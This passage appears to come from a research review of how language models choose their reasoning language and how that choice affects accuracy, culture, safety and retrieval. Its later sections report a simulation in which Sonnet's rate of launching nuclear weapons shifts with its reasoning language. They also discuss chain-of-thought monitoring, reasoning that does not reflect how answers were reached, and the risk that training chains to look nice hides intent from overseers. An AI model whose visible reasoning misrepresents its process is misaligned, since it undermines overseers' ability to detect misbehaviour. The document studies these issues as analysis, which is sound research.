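In *ExpLang*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to choose the reasoning language that works best instead of following a fixed habit. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 7,301 examples in English and 12 other languages, each beginning with a tag that named the reasoning language. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model chose its reasoning language by writing the tag itself.

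For the first quarter of this training, a bonus favored neglected languages:

bonus = 0.2 × k_min / k

Here k is the number of attempts in a given language and k_min is the number in the least-used language. If the model makes five attempts in English, two in Spanish and one in Thai, each English attempt earns 0.04, each Spanish attempt 0.10 and the Thai attempt 0.20. For the remaining three-quarters, a different bonus favored the languages in which other attempts had reached the right answer.

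The untuned model reasoned only in English. By the end of the first training stage, it chose English no more often than other languages, and by the end of the second, English dominated again. Gao and colleagues conclude that English was the most efficient language. But every question was in English, so a pull toward the prompt's language would also have returned the model to English. Repeating the training with Indonesian or Chinese questions would distinguish the two explanations.

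The detour through other languages improved accuracy only slightly. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model averaged 31.9%, compared with 30.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference of about a third of a problem.

Fine-tuning made the reasoning language much easier to control. With the tag set to one of the 12 trained languages, the model complied at least 99.7% of the time, whereas prefilling the untuned model had worked 72% to 74% of the time. In Indonesian, Hebrew, Romanian and Swahili, which were not in the training data, compliance rose from about 34% to about 75%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to about 28%. Accuracy still fell when the model had to reason in a language other than English. On a set of olympiad-style problems, it was 24.2% when the model chose its own language and 14.7% when the tag forced it to use one of the others.

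### Is the pull only in the last layers?

If a few hundred examples can change the reasoning language, the preference may depend on a small part of the network. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (*LinguaMap*, 2026) looked for that part with the logit lens. In Qwen3-32B, English was more probable than the question's language until about layer 55 of 64. Activations for the same question in different languages were very similar through the middle layers and diverged near the end.

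They then froze most of Qwen and trained only the last two or three layers (their text and appendix disagree on the number). The training data came from 2,500 business questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with reasoning in the language of the question. They gave BLOOM, an older multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, the same training, but only in its last layer. They report training 3% to 5% of each model's parameters, but their rounded parameter counts give 4.7% for Qwen and 7% for BLOOM.

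The results for Qwen3-32B are averages over the test languages. The score for XQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with the words in the correct answer. Each cell lists the scores for the untuned model, the model with only its last layers tuned, and the model with all its layers tuned, in that order.

| Test | Language consistency (%) | Score (%) |
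|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, with English instructions | 8.4 → 99.6 → 99.9 | 60.5 → 74.4 → 78.8 |
| School mathematics | 65.6 → 99.2 → 99.5 | 66.6 → 86.8 → 90.5 |
| XQuAD | 81.1 → 99.8 → 100.0 | 55.5 → 55.9 → 57.6 |
| XQuAD with misleading English text | 42.0 → 97.6 → 76.0 | 15.8 → 18.1 → 17.8 |

Tuning the last layers controlled the language about as well as tuning the whole model, and better on the final test. The higher scores probably have little to do with language, since accuracy also rose from 66.0% to 95.6% on English mathematics problems, where the model already responded in English every time. Tamo and colleagues cut responses off at 512 tokens, so the tuned model may have learned to finish within that limit. In Hindi, the XQuAD score fell from 29.5% to 17.1%, a loss that does not show up in the averages.

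BLOOM is the clearest example of fine-tuning that redirects the pull instead of removing it. Before fine-tuning, it answered 99.0% of English questions in English. That rate fell to 87.5% in the setting Tamo and colleagues chose, and to 34.6% in another they tried. None of the training questions were in English, so the model seems to have learned partly to avoid English rather than to match the user's language.

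Tamo and colleagues think the last layers control the language, but their experiment shows only that changing those layers is enough to change it. A preference could form earlier in the network and still be overridden by a change at the end. Once the altered layers have produced a few words of Spanish, the unaltered layers have Spanish text to continue, just as they would after prefilling.

They also report that cross-language similarity in the frozen layers stayed the same after training. This was guaranteed for any given prompt, because training changed nothing in those layers or below them. Tuning randomly chosen layers is a more informative control. On the general-knowledge test, it raised consistency to 98.3%, but accuracy fell to 1.7%. Tuning other layers can therefore change the language too, but tuning the last ones leaves the model able to answer.

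Fan and colleagues' training may have had a deeper effect. When they applied the lens to Qwen2.5-7B after LANG, they found the question's language throughout the layers. But their chart is hard to trust because it shows layers past 28, the model's last.

These results count against the claim that the pull is inherent, if "inherent" means that only extensive retraining can shift the reasoning language. Retraining two or three layers is enough, as is training on 817 examples, and some models need only an instruction. But models tend to drift back to English when nothing rewards another language, which supports a weaker version of the claim. When Fan and colleagues removed the language reward from LANG but kept the hints in the question's language, the share of MMATH problems the model solved in that language dropped from 28.6% to 3.1%.

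The evidence about layers concerns the language a model writes in. It is much weaker evidence of how a model weighs sources, because a model can pick the wrong one of two conflicting claims and state it in any language.

### What removal would require

The swap test already provides a measure for the weight given to sources. This measure, D, is how much more often a model follows a text when the question is in that text's language than when it is in another.

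Training that removed the pull would bring D close to zero. But a model that always followed the English text would also have a D of zero, so each language should also win about half of the contests decided by language. Similarly, the model should choose its reasoning language by which one gives better answers to the question, whatever language the user wrote it in.

Three further conditions would show that the model had learned something general:

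- The change should hold in languages that the fine-tuning did not use.
- It should hold on other kinds of task.
- The model should be as accurate as one that had the same training without the language goal. Comparison with the untuned model is too easy, since almost any training on mathematics improves mathematics.

The studies cover these conditions very unevenly.

| Study | Tested untrained languages | Tested other tasks | Compared accuracy with similar training without the language goal | Measured weight given to equal texts |
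|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy only | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anugraha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mofakhami and colleagues | Yes, but with ordinary examples in them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tamo and colleagues | No, apart from English | Yes | No | Only indirectly |

None of these studies measured D before and after training. Tamo and colleagues came closest, using XQuAD questions that included misleading English text. Tuning the last layers raised language consistency on these questions from 42.0% to 97.6%, but the score rose only from 15.8% to 18.1%. If the misleading text caused the untuned model's low score, it still misled the tuned model, which then gave its wrong answers in the right language. But they did not test the reverse, with misleading text in the user's language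 and correct text in English, so the low score could also reflect a difficulty with contradictory text in any language.

Training a model to stay in the prompt's language could even increase D. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a chain of thought that quotes English at length may earn nothing, so a model might learn to rely on sources it can quote in the user's language. This is a conjecture, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' tests, in which M-Prometheus-14B, the judge with multilingual training, usually favored the question's language. Nobody has reported the same model's preferences before that training.

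Running Östling and Kurfalı's swap test on the two Tiny Aya twins would show whether teaching a model to reason in the user's language also makes it favor that language more. The twins differ mainly in the language of the reasoning they were trained on. Mofakhami and colleagues have released the weights of both, so the experiment would require few resources.

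## When reasoning in the prompt's language helps and when it hurts

The right remedy depends on whether the pull toward the prompt's language is a fault. If reasoning in Indonesian only makes answers worse, developers should move the reasoning into English, as AdaMCoT mostly does for Llama. If Indonesian speakers benefit from it, it would be better to make the Indonesian reasoning more accurate. The evidence varies by task, and most of it comes from open reasoning models, which tend to reason in English.

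### Mathematics and exam questions

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, tested four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, looking first at how each began its reasoning on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Qwen3-30B-A3B opened with "Okay" at least 490 times in each language when the problems were in Spanish, Swahili, Japanese, Korean or Telugu. On Russian and Chinese problems it nearly always opened in the language of the problem, which fits the other evidence that Qwen3 models stay in Russian when prompted in it. Two smaller distilled R1 models often opened in Chinese on Japanese and Korean problems. Tam and colleagues call English and Chinese the models' "reasoning hubs".

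They then used prefilling to try to force the reasoning language. For each language, they collected samples of reasoning, counted the opening phrases, and prefilled the most common one, such as "Okay" for English or *Primero* ("first") for Spanish. If a model never began its reasoning in a language, they used a phrase from another model. A single prefilled word did not always keep the model reasoning in the chosen language. On Japanese problems, for example, the distilled Llama model reasoned in Japanese 75% of the time and in Chinese 15%.

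The figures below are averages over the seven languages other than English, calculated from the published scores.

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | No prefill | Prefilled in English | Prefilled in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, Llama 8B | 58.7 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| Distilled R1, Qwen 14B | 74.7 | 78.8 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.6 | 87.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.2 | 87.4 | 75.9 |

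Forcing models to reason in the problem's language lowered scores by about 12 points on average, while forcing them to reason in English raised scores by about 3. Qi and colleagues found a similar drop with prefilling. Tam and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, in which pushing a model away from its hub language hurts more than pushing it toward that language helps.

Part of the asymmetry arises because the two larger models already reasoned in English about most of these problems, so prefilling "Okay" changed almost nothing and could hardly have lowered their scores. The distilled models are more informative because they often started in another language. Starting in English raised their scores by 7.2 and 4.1 points, so English seems to be the better language for them to reason in, as well as one they often use.

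How much accuracy models lose by not reasoning in English also depends heavily on the language. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on Chinese problems was 85.9% with Chinese reasoning and 87.8% with English reasoning. On Swahili problems, it was 25.9% with Swahili reasoning and 57.4% with English reasoning. QwQ-32B did slightly better on Spanish problems when it reasoned in Spanish (93.2%) than in English (92.2%), so a pull toward the prompt's language would not have lowered its accuracy there.

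*MMMLU*, a version of the MMLU exam with human-checked translations, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Reasoning in English beat reasoning in the question's language by 2.9 points for Chinese, 5.1 for Spanish, 6.4 for Korean, 6.8 for Japanese and 13.6 for Swahili. Results for Swahili varied widely between models. QwQ-32B fell from 59.8% to 23.8% when it reasoned in Swahili instead of English. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1 point higher when reasoning in Swahili, although the same switch had lowered its MATH-500 score by 43 points.

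*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested two models on 1,240 school problems per language and confirms that the loss is larger in languages with little training data. Twi, a language of Ghana, was an exception because both models did so badly in it that the reasoning language made no significant difference.

One of Tam and colleagues' smaller experiments is relevant to the instruction-tuned models that Zheng and colleagues studied. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a reasoning mode that users can switch off, and it then writes an ordinary, shorter chain of thought. Across six languages, reasoning in English scored 6.3 points higher than reasoning in the problem's language with the mode on, but only 1.6 points higher with it off. Telugu accounts for all of that 1.6-point lead, since in the other five languages the problem's language scored 0.6 points higher on average. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests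 that the pull toward the prompt's language may do little harm when the chain of thought is short and the model knows the language well.

### Errors from misreading the question

A model that reasons in English about a Hindi question still has to understand the Hindi. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre et al., 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language on MGSM and on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Models usually scored higher when they reasoned in English, and the gap was larger on the science questions.

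They then examined the questions that QwQ-32B got wrong while reasoning in English. They used GPT-4o mini to check each chain of thought for parts of the question that had been mistranslated or left out. On MGSM, the share of errors attributed to translation ranged from 30% in well-represented languages to 77% in languages with little data. On GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 33% to 44%.

One of these errors is in a problem about Mike, who has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The other three each send him two five-page letters a week, and he sends each of them the same in return. He writes a page in six minutes, and the question is how many hours a week he spends writing. Reasoning in Hindi, the model calculated that 3 friends × 2 letters × 5 pages is 30 pages, or 180 minutes, and correctly answered 3 hours. Reasoning in English, it misread the Hindi to mean that Mike sends two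 letters a week in total, and answered 2 hours.

The Hindi sentence is partly to blame. Its literal meaning is "they send 2 letters in each week", so "each" applies to the weeks instead of the friends. Saji and colleagues produced the Hindi version with a translation system and checked it by hand, but this ambiguity remained. When reasoning in Hindi, the model may have reached the right reading by luck.

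The shares are also easy to overread. They are shares of the wrong answers, so the most that perfect translation could add is

maximum gain = (1 − accuracy) × share of errors due to mistranslation

If a model gets 90% of questions right and mistranslation causes 30% of its errors, avoiding those errors would raise its accuracy by at most 3 points. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched those of native speakers in 77% of 150 test cases, but they don't show whether the model would have avoided the errors by reasoning in the question's language. A model that misreads a Swahili sentence when translating it into English may also misread it when reasoning in Swahili.

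A better translation can fix such errors while the reasoning stays in English. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) began Qwen3-4B's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question, taken from the dataset. On the easiest level of PolyMath, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 81.1% to 91.9%.

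Real users don't supply a perfect translation, so Kang and colleagues also built a detector for questions the model had probably misunderstood. Translating only those questions, about 20% of the total, raised the average to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% they got by translating everything. Mistranslation is therefore a good reason to improve how models read Swahili rather than to make them reason in it.

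### Culture, safety and judgment

Reasoning in the prompt's language should help most on questions about a particular culture, since people mostly write about their customs in their own language. Tam and colleagues conclude that reasoning in a local language benefits cultural tasks, but their evidence is thin. They used CulturalBench, a test of everyday customs around the world. They kept every question in English and prefilled the reasoning in the main language of the country concerned. Average scores improved in only two regions, by 1.0 point in Southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania.

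The 2.9-point result in Oceania can't be an effect of language, because the countries there are Australia and New Zealand, for which the "local" prefill was "Okay", the same as the English one. If chance alone can produce 2.9 points, the 1.0 point in Southern Europe is very weak evidence of a language effect.

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, make a better case. They trained models to choose between English and one other language for each question, using examples in which one of the two had produced a better answer. For cultural questions, the other language was the one associated with the culture. Switching languages corrected more answers than it made wrong. As models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, this advantage stayed about the same on cultural tests but shrank on school mathematics. They conclude that scale alone won't let English replace the language of a culture.

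The overall scores don't fully support this. On a test of food customs, the trained model beat the original by 4.4 points at 4 billion parameters, 2.9 at 14 billion and 0.7 at 32 billion. On CulturalBench, the gains at the same sizes were 1.9, 3.3 and 0.7. The largest model gained little overall on either test, regardless of how it did on the questions where it switched.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) reports lower scores instead. Jinnai trained an 8-billion-parameter Japanese model to reason in Japanese, and it did so on every test. Its score fell from 88.3% to 86.7% on moral judgments about everyday life in Japan, and from 97.9% to 85.8% on a Japanese test of cultural bias. It also fell on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai suspects that training on mathematics and code had weakened the model's social judgment in general. Even so, reasoning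 in Japanese did not make up for the drop in scores.

The results on safety are no clearer. Tam and colleagues translated 2,000 prompts known to trigger OpenAI's moderation filter and measured how often each model produced a toxic response. They report that reasoning outside the hub languages reduces toxicity, and for their two larger models this held in four languages. Averaged over all four models, however, the rate was 7.2% with English reasoning and 7.9% with reasoning in the prompt's language. Russian accounts for nearly all the difference, with rates of 11.5% and 16.1% respectively. In each of the other six languages, the gap was at most 1 percentage point.

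The reasoning language can change a model's decisions even when there is no correct answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a simulation in which Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could launch nuclear weapons. The reasoning language affected how often it launched them more than the prompt language did. With an English prompt, it launched them in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%.

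Without any instruction about how to reason, the launch rate with an English prompt was 40%, and telling the model to analyze in English more than doubled it. It would therefore be rash to conclude that Japanese makes models peaceful. Developers can't use accuracy to choose a reasoning language for questions like this. The more basic problem is that the decision depends so much on the language.

### Source passages in the user's language

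A preference for text in the prompt's language can be useful when the alternatives have the same content. In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions in 12 languages, each with the passage that contained the answer, either in English or in the question's language. For non-English questions, the model was consistently more accurate when the passage was in the question's language, and it was much more likely to answer in that language.

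Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from the scoring. Jang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference answer. The model answered in English more often when given an English passage, and a correct English answer to a Korean question would presumably count as wrong, even though its only fault was the language. The experiment used only one model, and Jang and colleagues present it as motivation for their main work on retrieval.

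Their other argument is that a search system should rank a passage in the user's own language above an equally good one in a language they may not know, because the user can read and check it. This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but it doesn't apply to bilingual users or to subjects on which the best sources are in another language.

The preference becomes a fault when it outweighs content. On Belebele, BM25, a retrieval method based on matching words, strongly favored passages in the question's language. Its top result was the right passage in that language only 50% of the time, and an irrelevant passage in that language 44% of the time. Models in the swap test had a similar problem, since language should not have decided between two sources that contradicted each other. A remedy should keep the preference as a tiebreaker but remove it where the sources disagree.

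### Reasoning that people can read

Users also have a reason to want reasoning in their own language even when it is somewhat less accurate, because they can check it. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) includes a Swahili word problem about kittens. The model's chain of thought expressed uncertainty about what the Swahili meant and included several possible readings. The model then multiplied 3 by 12 instead of 3 by 7 and gave a final answer that didn't mention the uncertainty. A user who could read the reasoning would have known to be careful with that answer.

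Readable reasoning is also useful to the people and programs that watch models for dangerous behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that when a model thinks in human language, others can monitor its reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave.

This argument doesn't always favor the prompt's language. A safety team that works in English would rather read English than Telugu, whatever language the user wrote in. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' tests, translating finished chains into English barely changed accuracy, so a developer could probably serve both the team and the user by letting a model reason in English and showing the user a translation. This adds delay and some errors but avoids the accuracy loss from reasoning in a weak language.

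Training a model to reason readably in the user's language can also be difficult. Jinnai rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 steps only 6 of 192 reasoning chains contained any Japanese. A version further pretrained on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. Other teams have changed a model's reasoning language with a few hundred examples, so Jinnai's deliberately brief imitation stage may have made the task harder.

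A readable chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the last third of each chain and making the model answer immediately. In ten of eleven languages, the 32B distilled model lost between 16% and 43% of its correct answers, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the deleted steps. In Telugu, accuracy more than doubled. Readers therefore can't assume that every step contributed to the answer. The reasoning as a whole may still have mattered, because the earlier steps may already have contained the answer in many cases.

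Jinnai's model began 85% of its reasoning chains with a question, in Japanese, about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The question emerged during reinforcement learning and appeared on ordinary mathematics and coding tasks. An overseer who took it literally would think the model was checking its permissions, when it was probably repeating a phrase that training had happened to reinforce.

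An overseer also can't infer from a chain in one language what a user will see in another. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the visible reasoning of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in seven languages. They used only pairs in which both answers were right and scored how well the steps matched. On their scale, 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is typical of a sentence and its translation. The averages were between 0.50 and 0.63. Two English chains for differently worded versions of the same question matched better than an English chain and one in another language, so random variation alone doesn't explain the differences. Sun and colleagues treat the differences as divergence rather than error, since there can be several good ways to reach an answer.

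Pressure to make reasoning readable could also make it less honest. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes monitoring as valuable but fragile. It advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Rewarding a model for reasoning in the right language is milder pressure, because the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning reveals. Developers would still need to test separately whether users can read the reasoning and whether the reward makes it a less reliable guide to the model's behavior.

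### Reasoning language by type of task

The ratings below apply mainly to open reasoning models.

| Task | Better-supported reasoning language | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics and science | English, or sometimes Chinese | Strong; several teams agree |
| School mathematics in a well-represented language | Little difference in the larger models | Moderate |
| Questions in a language the model reads poorly | English, with a good translation of the question | Strong for mathematics |
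| General knowledge exams | English, by a few points in most languages | Moderate |
| Open-ended writing | Little difference | Limited; one closely matched pair of models |
| Cultural knowledge | Unclear | Weak and conflicting |
| Refusing harmful requests | Unclear; varies by language and model | Weak |
| Decisions without a correct answer | None; accuracy can't settle it | One simulation shows a large effect |
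| Reasoning that someone must check | The reader's language, directly or in translation | Good arguments, few direct tests |
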